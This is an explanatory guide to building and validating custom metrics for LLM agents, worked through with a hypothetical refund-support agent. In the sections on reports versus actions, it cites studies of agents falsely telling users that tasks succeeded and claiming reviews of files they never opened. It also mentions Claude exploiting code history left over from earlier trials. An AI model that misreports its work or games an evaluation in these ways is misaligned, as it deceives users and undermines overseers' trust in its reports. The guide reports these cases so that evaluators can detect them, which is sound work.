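# Designing and validating custom metrics for LLM agents

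## What an agent evaluation consists of

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Besides answering questions as a chatbot does, it can look up an order, change a booking or move money. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes agents in nearly the same way, as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools to act with. To evaluate an agent, someone gives it a job, records what happens and applies a rule to decide how well the job went. A metric is a rule that turns those observations into a number, such as the percentage of jobs the agent completed correctly.

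Teams that write their own metrics have few settled conventions to follow. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published a call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" and asks which terms the field should standardise. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines most of the terms a newcomer needs.

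### A refund agent under test

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that may refund orders. The agent can look up customers and orders, issue a refund, and hand a conversation to a human employee. It works under a written policy with four rules:

- The agent must verify the customer's identity.
- It may refund an item only within 30 days of delivery.
- It must get the customer's confirmation before it issues the refund.
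- Any refund above $100 needs an employee's approval.

The shop is invented, but researchers have tested agents in very similar ones. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has agents handle returns, exchanges and cancellations at a simulated retailer with 1,000 orders and a policy document.

A *task* is one test case with defined inputs and conditions for success. In one of the shop's tasks, a customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked nine days ago and asks for a refund. The inputs are the request, the policy and a database that contains the order. The agent succeeds if it follows the policy and the only change to the database is one $64 refund for that order. A *suite* is a collection of tasks with a common purpose. The shop's refund suite would also need tasks in which the agent should refuse a refund, such as one where the kettle arrived 45 days ago.

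A *trial* is one attempt by the agent at a task. In most tests of this kind, a second language model plays the customer. Yao and colleagues gave theirs a hidden instruction with an identity, a goal and some preferences, which the agent had to draw out in conversation. The *transcript* is the full record of the trial, including every message, tool call and tool result. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends, which for the refund agent means the contents of the shop's database.

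Two pieces of software, both called harnesses, run during a trial. The agent harness, or scaffold, makes the model into an agent by passing it messages, carrying out its tool calls and returning the results. The evaluation harness runs the test. It resets the database, starts the simulated customer, records the transcript and collects the grades. Only the agent harness runs when the shop serves real customers.

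A score therefore describes a model and an agent harness together, and faults in the agent harness or the evaluation harness can distort it. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed errors in the tasks and grading and switched to a less restrictive agent harness. An evaluation harness can also inflate a score. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the code history left from earlier trials. If the shop's evaluation harness did not reset the database between trials, a refund from the first trial could let the second pass even if the agent did nothing.

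### What the agent reports and what it did

At the end of the kettle trial, the agent may write "Your refund of $64 has been processed" while the refunds table is empty. The transcript contains this claim, and the outcome shows that it is false.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent's last message claimed success in 45 to 48% of failed trials in the airline and retail tasks. The share was only 3% of failed trials in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, but Advani warns that a single domain with 15 such cases cannot establish the cause. About 6% of all the conversations, including successful ones, ended in a false claim of success. Advani's labels rest on the wording of the last message and a failed check of the final state,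 so in some of these cases the agent may have issued the wrong refund rather than none.

Newer models do the same in other kinds of work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files and checked the transcripts to see which files the agents had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report either claimed a full review or did not mention the skipped files. An agent's closing message is therefore poor evidence of what it did.

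Checking only the outcome can miss whether the agent told the user the truth. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two trials in which an agent tried to deliver some audio clips by a route that the tool rejected. One agent apologised for the error; the other told the user it had delivered the clips. Both later got permission and completed the delivery another way, so the final state was the same and the outcome check gave them the same reward. A shop that cares whether its agent tells customers the truth has to grade the transcript as well as the database.

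### Code, models and people as graders

A *grader* turns a transcript or an outcome into a verdict or a number. For the kettle task, a code grader could be a short script that queries the refunds table for one row with the right order and amount. The script costs almost nothing to run and gives the same verdict every time. Its main weakness is rigidity. One of the CORE-Bench errors Anthropic found was a grader that expected 96.124991… and penalised the answer 96.12.

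An *LLM judge* is a language model instructed to give a verdict. It can read the whole conversation and cope with wording that nobody predicted, so it can assess things that a simple script cannot, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. Its verdicts may vary between runs and may also be wrong in a consistent direction. For example, the judges that Advani tested tended to take confident closing language as a sign that the agent had finished the job. A team has to compare a judge's verdicts with human ones before relying on it.

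A person who knows the refund policy well can grade almost anything, including situations that the policy's writers never considered. Teams also use human verdicts to check LLM judges. But people are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree with one another.

Most agent evaluations combine different types of graders. In one of Anthropic's illustrative tasks, an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the ticket is resolved, that a refund exists, that the agent verified the customer's identity, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. An LLM judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution, and based its answer on the policy.

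The team then has to choose how to combine the verdicts. It can require every grader to pass, but then an agent that issues the correct refund can fail because of a curt tone. It can instead add up weighted scores, which lets a warm tone partly make up for a missing refund. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) require an agent to meet every condition to pass a task in Thinkingbox, their test of 507 business tasks, including refunds.

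### Construct, measurement, metric and threshold

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) separates four decisions that people often conflate when they discuss evaluation: what they want to know, how they observe it, what number they compute and how high the number should be. The paper reports interviews with 19 practitioners about how they evaluate products built on language models. It also cites earlier interviews in which practitioners, when asked about their quality goals, named a number, perplexity, instead of a goal. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

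Policy compliance in the refund agent shows how the decisions differ. The *construct* is the quality the shop wants to know about, in this case whether the agent acts as the written policy requires. The shop still has to define what counts as compliance. For example, it has to decide whether the agent complied if it issued a refund and only then asked the customer to confirm, and the customer said yes.

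The *measurement* is the procedure that produces observations. The shop might use a script to check the amount, the delivery date and the identity check, and an LLM judge to find the point in the transcript where the customer confirmed. Each of these requirements is a *criterion*, a stated requirement that a grader checks. The *metric* is the rule that turns the verdicts into a number, here the percentage of trials that meet every criterion. If 188 trials out of 200 do, the agent scores 94%. The *threshold* is the value that the shop counts as good enough. With a threshold of 98%, the agent is not ready. (Van der Maden and colleagues call this last item a criterion, which invites confusion with the requirements that graders check.)

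Adjusting one of these decisions does not fix a mistake in another. Yao and colleagues graded their retail agents on the final database and on whether the replies contained required information. Their policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a return, but they acknowledge that an agent could skip this step and still pass. If the refund shop measured compliance in the same way, it could raise its threshold to 100% and still approve an agent that never asks for confirmation, because the measurement doesn't check for it.

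*Position* (2025), a paper that treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social-science measurement, makes a related distinction between debates about what a concept means and debates about whether an instrument captures it. One benefit of separating them is that more people can contribute. The shop's finance and legal staff may have no view on how to write a judge's instructions, but they should have one on what counts as a breach of the refund policy.

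### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistent a measurement's results are under the same conditions. If an LLM judge grades one stored transcript five times and changes its verdict twice, its reliability is poor.

*Validity*, here short for construct validity, is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct. A team can argue for that interpretation with several kinds of evidence.

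A measure can be consistent and wrong. Gobo (2021), in *Replicability. Politics and Poetics of Accountability, Validation and Legitimation*, quotes a textbook example by the methodologists Edward Carmines and Richard Zeller of a yardstick that is 40 inches long instead of 36. It measures an 80-inch door as 72 inches every time. They call the yardstick "quite reliable but totally invalid". A grader that searches the agent's last message for the word "refunded" has the same defect. It gives the same result on the same transcript every time, but it passes an agent that says it refunded a customer when it didn't.

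### Why agents are harder to score than answers

To score a single answer, a grader needs the question, the answer and a standard of correctness. An agent takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. If a customer has two kettle orders and the refund agent opens the wrong one, it may then perform the verification, confirmation and refund correctly, but for the wrong order. The retail tasks in Thinkingbox take 4.4 actions on average, and its travel-booking tasks take 8.8. A final result of "fail" doesn't show which action went wrong.

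An agent also changes its environment, so its mistakes can do harm before anyone acts on its answer. A wrong refund, for example, has already moved money. Testers therefore need a copy of the environment that they can reset, and graders that check for damage as well as success. Li and colleagues check for missing effects, incorrect effects, and extra ones, such as a change to an unrelated customer's record.

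An agent can often complete a task in more than one acceptable way. The refund agent can read the policy before or after the customer's order, so a grader that accepts only one sequence will fail good trials. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced, not the route it took. This advice doesn't fully apply to the refund agent, because the confirmation rule concerns the sequence of events.

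Sometimes the acceptable end state varies too. Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Yao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by writing each task so that only one final database could be correct. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates for ambiguity. Allowing only one correct outcome makes grading simple but excludes requests with several good resolutions.

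Finally, the same agent can pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next. In the Thinkingbox tests, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of its trials, but it succeeded in all 20 trials on only 47.53% of the tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts, but passed only 12 of them every time. Scores for a whole test suite also vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers ten runs each of six agent configurations on a standard set of software repairs, where single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied somewhat at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words.

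The variation is sometimes small. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface, one agent received identical scores in all five runs on 48 of 50 tasks. The refund shop cannot know in advance how much its own agent's scores will vary, so it has to run each task several times. It also has to find the source of any variation. If the verdict on the kettle task changes between trials, the agent may have behaved differently, or the judge may have graded the same behaviour differently. The shop can test the judge by grading one stored transcript repeatedly. The agent's behaviour is then fixed, so any change in the verdict comes from the judge.

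## Why standard measures do not fit most agents

A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that different people can test different agents and compare the results. τ-bench is one, and its retail tasks closely resemble the refund shop's work. The shop could run its agent on those tasks, report the score and never write a measure of its own. The usual argument against this shortcut has four premises:

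1. Whether an agent did its job well depends on the goals and rules of the organisation that uses it.
2. Public benchmarks sample other work, under other rules.
3. A score from one setup does not carry over to a different one.
4. Requests to a live service arrive without correct answers attached, so nobody can simply count how many the agent got right.

A team needs its own tasks and criteria, but it can often use a standard formula to turn verdicts into a number. The premises of the argument that a team has to define its own metric are largely right, but they support only this narrower conclusion. Some teams also manage without a metric of their own.

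### Local rules decide what counts as success

Suppose a second shop sells the same kettle but accepts returns for 60 days. An agent that grants a refund requested on day 45 breaks the first shop's policy but follows the second's. The two transcripts could match word for word, so a grader without the shop's policy can't tell whether the refund was correct.

Agents also differ in their goals. Descript, whose agent helps people edit video, built its tests around three aims, which Anthropic lists as "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". The second aim would not suit a refund agent, because granting every customer's request would soon cost its owner a lot of money.

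Sometimes the goal also determines the formula. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government institutes in nine countries and the EU, gives the example of software that screens job applicants. A company that fears missing strong candidates should look at recall, the share of strong candidates that the software selects. A company that wants to filter out weak candidates should look at precision, the share of selected candidates who are strong. The two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the same software works well, even on the same applications.

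Any team can track other measures, such as response time, error rates and cost per task, in much the same way. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams whose agents serve real users and found that teams commonly measure productivity by comparing how long a job takes with and without the agent. The refund shop can time a refund without a custom metric, but a fast refund may still violate the shop's policy.

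### Public benchmarks sample other work

Pan and colleagues also ran a survey in which 69 respondents with deployed agents described uses in 26 fields, including banking, healthcare and retail. Benchmarks are less varied. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, which found that agent development centres on programming and fits poorly with the occupations where most labour and economic value lie.

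Benchmark tasks can differ from real work in form as well as subject. They usually state their goal in full. According to Lu and colleagues, companies' real requests often leave constraints unstated and require information spread across several documents, and the experts who judge the results change their standards over time. They built AlphaEval from 94 tasks supplied by seven companies to preserve these difficulties. Scores ranged from 62.0 out of 100 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. The gap may partly reflect harder tasks or stricter grading in human resources, so it doesn't prove that agents are worse at such work in general. Still, a company that wants an agent for human resources would learn little from the overall average.

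A benchmark on the right subject can still omit the rule that matters most. For example, τ-bench's retail tasks omit the rule about the customer's confirmation. Public benchmarks can also contain plain mistakes. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) cites audits that found frequent validity flaws in widely used benchmarks.

Public scores can still be useful. An agent that follows an airline's rules well may also follow a shop's rules well, though whether rankings on one test predict results elsewhere is an empirical question. Some of the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed consulted leaderboards when choosing a model, and one used them to "narrow down my search". But none ran a broad public test suite to evaluate the finished product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose. The refund shop could use public scores to shorten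 its list of candidate models, but it would need other evidence to justify letting one of them issue refunds.

### A score belongs to one setup

Lu and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the same tasks in two commercial products. It scored 64.41 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. The 11-point difference came from the harness, the software around the model. If the refund shop builds its own harness for that model, it cannot predict how well its agent will perform from either score.

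Published results seldom let a reader separate the effect of the model from the effect of the scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined earlier results for nine agent benchmarks. Only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of the study's models with the same scaffold. On the other seven, a higher score could have come from a better model or from better scaffolding.

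The AlphaEval comparison shows that a model's score can change with the setup, but it doesn't show that the ranking of models changes. If Codex lowered every model's score by 11 points, the ranking would stay the same and a buyer could still use it. Pan and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the effects are so uniform. They found that prompts and scaffolds become fitted to a particular model's behavior, so a newer model can break a working agent. Some teams keep an old model running alongside the new one for this reason. Upgrading to a model with a higher public score can therefore make a company's agent worse.

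### Live requests come without answers

When the refund shop writes the kettle task, it also writes down the correct final state of the database. No one has written down the correct final state for a message that a customer will send tomorrow. Software testers call any way to tell a right result from a wrong one an *oracle*, and the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem.

Agents that write code are unusually easy to check, because a program either compiles and passes its tests or doesn't. Pan and colleagues contrast them with agents that handle insurance work, whose developers learn of mistakes only later, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Regulated fields also have little public data, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling cases.

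The shop can catch some wrong answers in live work without knowing the full correct answer. A script can search every live conversation for refunds above $100 that no employee approved, or for refunds paid more than 30 days after delivery. The shop can also turn old requests into test cases once an employee has worked out what should have happened. Someone still has to judge whether the agent was right to hand an angry customer to a human employee, because neither method settles that.

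The oracle problem also affects every measure of correctness, whether standard or custom. Because of it, the shop can't get a score just by counting correct answers in its live traffic. The shop has reason to write its own criteria because of the other premises, above all that the policy is its own.

### What teams do in practice

The most quoted figure on this subject is that 75% of teams use no benchmark. It comes from the 20 case studies by Pan and colleagues, so it represents 15 teams. People often attribute it to their separate survey, which had 306 responses. This is an easy mistake to make because the figure appears in the paper's introduction as "75% of teams", without the number of teams studied. Only 86 of the survey responses concerned agents in production or pilot use, and many results rest on even fewer answers because every question was optional.

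Pan and colleagues define a benchmark as any curated set of tasks with expected outputs. The remaining five teams built their own. One started from scratch with expert-labelled answers, and four assembled theirs from material such as test cases, logs and support tickets. So none of the 20 teams relied on a public benchmark to evaluate its agent, which supports the argument for local tasks better than the 75% figure does. The researchers recruited largely through their professional networks, and they warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

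Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Of these, 63% had low confidence that a model update improves their product, 25.9% had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task. With so few companies, one answer changes a percentage by almost four points. The survey shows that many companies lack a measure they trust, but not that writing one would solve the problem. According to Anthropic, when users complain that an agent seems worse after a change, a team without such a measure can only guess whether the users are right.

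A team can also have plenty of evaluation results and not know how to act on them, a problem Van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. Their interviewees often couldn't use their data to make improvements because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, document retrieval or the model. Suppose the refund agent's compliance falls from 94% to 88%. The agent may have retrieved last year's policy, misread the current one or received poor instructions, and each fault needs a different repair.

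A custom metric can share this weakness with any public score. One interviewee reduced it by linking every test to a written requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had broken. Another kept only measures "that I can actively do something to improve". Steunebrink similarly wants benchmarks to produce diagnostic results as well as an average. The refund shop would do this by reporting failures separately for identity, the 30-day limit, confirmation and approval. It would then know where to start looking, although it would still have to read transcripts to find the cause.

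### What shared tools and guidance standardise

Anthropic's guide, however, tells readers, "You don't need to invent an evaluation from scratch." It offers methods for several common types of agent and tells readers to extend them to their own domain. The refund shop can copy the method of checking a refunds table, but it must still supply the policy that decides which refunds belong there. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start.

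Shared software removes another part of the work. Before Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), setting up one agent benchmark could take a person-week. HAL lets a developer run an agent on nine benchmarks through one interface, and it records costs and transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues used it to run 21,730 trials, which cost about $40,000 in total. But each benchmark still has its own tasks and scoring rules. The customer-service tasks concern an airline, and the researchers list retail among the fields they left out.

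A leaderboard also needs people to keep it current, and the team behind Princeton University's *HAL* has paused adding new models, according to its website. The software may last longer than the rankings. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh et al., 2026) argues that existing tasks, environments and tools let builders spend their effort on domain expertise and validation. That is a good reason for the shop to borrow a harness, though it would still have to decide what its agent should do.

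Official guidance has a similar limit. The NAAIMES guide, completed in July 2026, tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they run anything, and to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. But it is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and it expressly leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results. It also leaves out evaluations of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which coordinates the network this year, says the next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. In February 2026, UK AISI had described best practice for evaluating whole AI systems, rather than models, as unsettled.

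NIST does more to help organisations write their own tests. Its January draft covers agents and sets out practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Its August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for designing an assessment around their own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) ANSI (2026), the body that coordinates American standards, presents the framework as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". NIST's latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out in November and instead covers how much AI improves people's ability to do something. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.

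These documents standardise the procedure but leave the choice of metric open, and NIST has done so deliberately. In a 2025 outline for a possible international standard on AI testing, NIST proposed a general framework without specific prescriptions because methods were changing so quickly. In an undated draft on its measurement research, NIST wrote that it did not believe anyone could develop a single meaningful metric for all of AI.

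A standard procedure is still useful because it can keep the refund shop from testing with a leftover database or changing its judge halfway through a comparison. But the shop has to decide for itself whether a refund on day 31 is a small lapse or a serious breach.

### Managing without a metric

If no standard measure fits an agent, a team can observe how the agent performs in real use instead of building a custom metric. In the study by Pan and colleagues, the 15 teams without benchmarks relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live system. In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some customers one version of the agent and the rest another, then compares the results. The company still needs a number to compare, but it can use one it already records, such as the number of complaints or repeat contacts.

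Such methods have an advantage over an invented score because they are based on actual customers with actual problems, and for some products they may be enough. They work less well for the refund shop. A customer who wrongly receives a refund on day 45 will probably be delighted, so satisfaction could rise as compliance falls.

Van der Maden and colleagues heard about a milder version of this. In one team's user tests, the system would do something only loosely related to the request. The engineers saw a bug, but the user thought the system had done what they wanted. Simple ratings also hide the reason for a complaint. An interviewee who worked on legal research said a thumbs-down couldn't show which of several possible errors had occurred.

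Human review is another substitute. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods used human checks, compared with 52% who used LLM judges and 42% who used fixed rules. Many teams also limit what the agent can do alone, and 68% of deployed agents take no more than about ten steps before a person intervenes. If an employee approves every refund, the shop doesn't need to know exactly how often its agent is wrong. Before letting the agent pay small refunds unsupervised, the shop needs an estimate of that error rate, and an A/B test would put customers and the shop's money at risk while measuring it.

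### What a custom metric costs

A shop that writes its own measure can't easily compare its scores with anyone else's, and outsiders can learn little from the final percentage alone. If its agent scores 94% and a competitor announces 97% on a private test, the competitor's agent may be better, or the competitor's test may have easier tasks or looser rules. NAAIMES advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders whenever they compare outputs. The shop can do this across versions of its own agent, and it can ask rival suppliers to run their agents on its tasks.

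A team that defines its own metric can choose one that flatters its agent. In the shop's earlier result, 188 of 200 trials met every criterion. Suppose each of the 12 failed trials broke exactly one of the policy's four rules. If the team measures compliance as the share of trials that follow every rule, the agent scores 94% and misses the 98% threshold for launch. If it checks each rule separately, the agent passes 788 of 800 checks, or 98.5%, and is ready to launch. Both formulas are defensible, but a team that calculates both before choosing can convince itself that the more convenient one is right.

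Teams have reasons to want their agents to score well. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees described using evaluations to make "data backed cases" for continued funding. The paper also cites a survey at Microsoft in which 46.5% of respondents reported choosing metrics ad hoc. This isn't evidence of dishonesty, but wishful thinking can easily influence an ad hoc choice. The shop can guard against this by setting the criteria, formula and threshold before it sees any results. A public benchmark removes some of this freedom, though a company can still decide which of its scores to publish.

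A custom metric occasionally becomes widely used. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wanted to follow the progress of agents over several years. Benchmark scores were poorly suited to this because each benchmark has its own scale, and strong models eventually reach the top of it. In March 2025 METR proposed the *time horizon*. Its researchers timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and ran agents on the same tasks. They then fitted a curve in which an agent's chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). Here β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so an agent with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours.

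Forecasters and AI companies widely adopted the measure. Its unit is easy to understand, and METR applied the same procedure to many models, which is never done for most private metrics. Time Horizon 1.1, a January 2026 revision, added tasks, especially long ones. Critics object that the tasks are tidier and easier to grade than ordinary work, and that people who already know a codebase finish much faster than the outsiders METR often timed. The estimates for the strongest agents are also uncertain, because few tasks are long enough to challenge those agents. METR acknowledges many of these limits.

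Knowing the length of the software tasks an agent can complete 50% of the time doesn't help the refund shop decide whether to launch its agent. A refund takes an employee a few minutes, and the shop wants the agent to follow its policy 98% of the time.

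## Deciding what the metric should measure

The refund shop's managers want to know whether their agent is good. No grader can check that, and the managers may mean different things by it. Support may care about polite replies, and finance about money paid out wrongly. Writing down the decision that the metric must inform narrows the question. Suppose an employee currently approves every refund, and the shop has to decide whether to let the agent pay refunds of up to $100 without approval. Payments to the wrong person matter far more to that decision than curt replies.

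*LLJ Cards* (2026) provides documentation templates in which people who use LLM judges record the goal of the evaluation, a definition of the concept being measured, the criteria that stand for it and the limits of those criteria. It also warns against letting the judge's capabilities drive the design. The shop could easily make that mistake, because a judge can score politeness from a prompt, while comparing refunds with delivery dates requires a script.

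### From transcripts to criteria

Someone has to read transcripts to find out how the agent fails. *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) describes a procedure adapted from qualitative research. A person who knows the domain writes free-form notes on what went wrong in each transcript, groups similar notes into named kinds of failure, and counts each kind. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends a varied pool of about 100 transcripts. The annotator should label at least the first 30 without a model's help, because early suggestions can bias their judgement. After that, a model can search for similar cases for the annotator to accept or reject.

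Husain and Shankar have the reader stop when new transcripts no longer reveal a new kind of failure or change an existing one. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of security flaws in agent-written code, used a stricter rule, stopping only after two consecutive batches of 50 transcripts produced nothing new. Either rule can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it.

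One mistake often causes several others, so the reader also needs a rule for which one to record. Husain and Shankar suggest starting with the first failure in each transcript. *AgentRx* (2026) instead marks the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. If the refund agent misspells a customer's name, corrects it, and then opens the wrong order, a reader following *AgentRx* would record the opening of the wrong order.

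Suppose the shop reads 100 transcripts from its pilot, applies that rule and finds failures in 24 of them:

| Failure | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Paid the refund before the customer confirmed it | 8 |
| Refused a valid refund by counting 30 days from the order, not the delivery | 6 |
| Explained a refusal curtly | 5 |
| Told the customer that a refund had gone through when it had not | 4 |
| Paid a refund without verifying the customer's identity | 1 |

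The shop decides to measure whether the agent checks the customer's identity and leaves tone for later. Curt refusals are more frequent than missed identity checks, but a missed check could send money to a thief, and curtness has little to do with whether the agent can pay refunds on its own.

The six wrong refusals show that the policy doesn't supply all the criteria the metric needs. Its four rules only restrict when the agent may pay, so an agent that refused everyone would obey all of them. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it tested web search in Claude. It needed both questions that Claude should answer from memory and questions that called for a search, because testing only one kind encourages Claude to search too rarely or too often.

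The shop then has to word each criterion so that people can check it. Anthropic's test for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. "The agent gets the customer's confirmation" fails this test if a customer replies "just sort it out", which one reviewer might accept and another reject. The shop decides that the customer must agree after the agent has named the item and the amount. It ends up with four criteria:

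1. The agent pays a refund when the policy allows one, for the right item and amount, and otherwise pays nothing.
2. Before paying, it verifies the customer's identity and, for any refund above $100, gets an employee's approval.
3. Before paying, it states the item and amount, and the customer agrees.
4. What it tells the customer about the refund matches the database at the end of the conversation.

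Criteria 3 and 4 probably need an LLM judge. Husain and Shankar advise labelling 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure a judge looks for, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

A published list of failures can remind a team what to look for, but only the team's own transcripts show which failures are common. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes its author's early list, which omitted the failures that dominated the project's transcripts even though public lists covered related categories.

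### How grading changes the criteria

The shop had to define confirmation more precisely because a customer wrote something unexpected. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this kind of change *criteria drift*, in which people change their standards as they grade outputs. They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write checks for a language model's answers. GPT-4 proposes criteria, which the developer can edit. It then writes several checks for each criterion, as code or as instructions for an LLM judge, while the developer marks a sample of answers good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those marks.

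Nine practitioners used the tool for up to 40 minutes each. Most worked on the supplied task, in which a model picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the answers, but they discovered many of them by grading. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns.

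Grading also revealed meanings that participants had not put into words. They all wanted to keep hashtags out of the answers, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to return "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only one of them.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged outputs. They doubt that more time would settle the criteria, and compare the problem to the law, where new cases keep raising new questions. A study of nine people in one short session, mostly working on one simple task, can't establish such a general claim. But it is plausible that judging outputs changes people's criteria, and teachers are known to revise their marking schemes as they see more students' work.

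Relaxing a criterion calls for more caution than adding one. Suppose the shop finds that its agent promises refunds "by tonight" when banks take several days. The shop can add a criterion for this because it always cared about false promises and had not thought of this one. Suppose it also finds that the agent often pays refunds before asking customers to confirm. Customers always say yes afterwards, so a manager proposes to count that as confirmation. This would raise the score without improving the agent. It can help to ask whether the shop would accept the same conduct from an employee.

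### When to freeze the criteria

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher et al., 2026) compared what people want before and after seeing a model's outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had used dietary advice or tutoring. Each wrote criteria for three prompts, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three model answers. Five language models did the same.

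The participants' criteria did change. The dietitians wrote none about understandable wording beforehand but added an average of 4.2 afterwards. Some additions responded to mistakes in the answers, as when a dietitian ruled out two diets that an answer had recommended. Others reflected features that happened to be in the answers, such as a bulleted list of foods. The criteria of experts, lay users and models also became more alike, perhaps because all three were reacting to the same conspicuous features. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of the change was real drift and how much was *overfitting*, the machine-learning term for fitting one set of examples so closely that the result works badly on others.

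Their study can't settle this, because nobody applied the revised criteria to fresh answers. The shop can test its own criteria on transcripts it has set aside, preferably from a different version of its agent. If a new criterion flags conversations that the finance director also considers bad, that is evidence that the criterion is useful. If it mainly penalises good conversations for lacking a bulleted list, the shop should drop it.

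When the shop should finalize its criteria depends on why they drift. If drift is mostly learning, criteria frozen early will leave out what the experts have yet to learn, so the shop should keep revising them until it learns nothing new from further transcripts. If drift is mostly overfitting, experts should set their standards before they see any outputs and be suspicious of later additions. Practitioners disagree about this timing. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls writing a rubric before looking at any data a common mistake, while Szymanski and colleagues want experts to write detailed criteria first.

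This conflict is smaller than it sounds for the refund agent, because the shop had a written policy before it had an agent, and nobody needs transcripts to know that identity checks matter. No transcript in the pilot showed a large refund without approval, but the approval rule still belongs on the list. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) similarly argues that scoring rules drawn from data have to cover every input, not just the cases they came from. Transcripts were still essential for discovering the false claims about refunds and the ambiguity in "confirmation".

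The shop can therefore write down its fixed rules first, add failures and sharpen definitions while it reads, and freeze the list before it grades the trials that will decide the launch. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) froze its list of failure types only when another pass through the cases turned up no new recurring failures. If the shop later changes a criterion, it should regrade the old trials so that old and new scores remain comparable.

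### Experts, users and models as sources of criteria

Szymanski and colleagues also found that experts, lay users and models had different criteria. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and protein. Lay users cared more about plain language, layout and cost. The models' criteria mostly restated the prompt and sometimes contradicted the experts' criteria. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step of an equation, but a model's criterion called for a breakdown of the next steps.

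The paper proposes involving each group at a different stage. Experts write criteria before anyone sees outputs and, if the budget allows, return later to look for errors. Users contribute during usability tests, which a team would run anyway. Models check that the criteria cover every requirement in the prompt and help people reword vague criteria. In the refund shop, finance and support staff would set the standards, pilot customers could say whether they understood what they were agreeing to, and a model could look for policy clauses that no criterion covers. This division of labour is sensible but untested. The study did not check whether any group's criteria produced better scores, and its 2024 models received minimal instructions.

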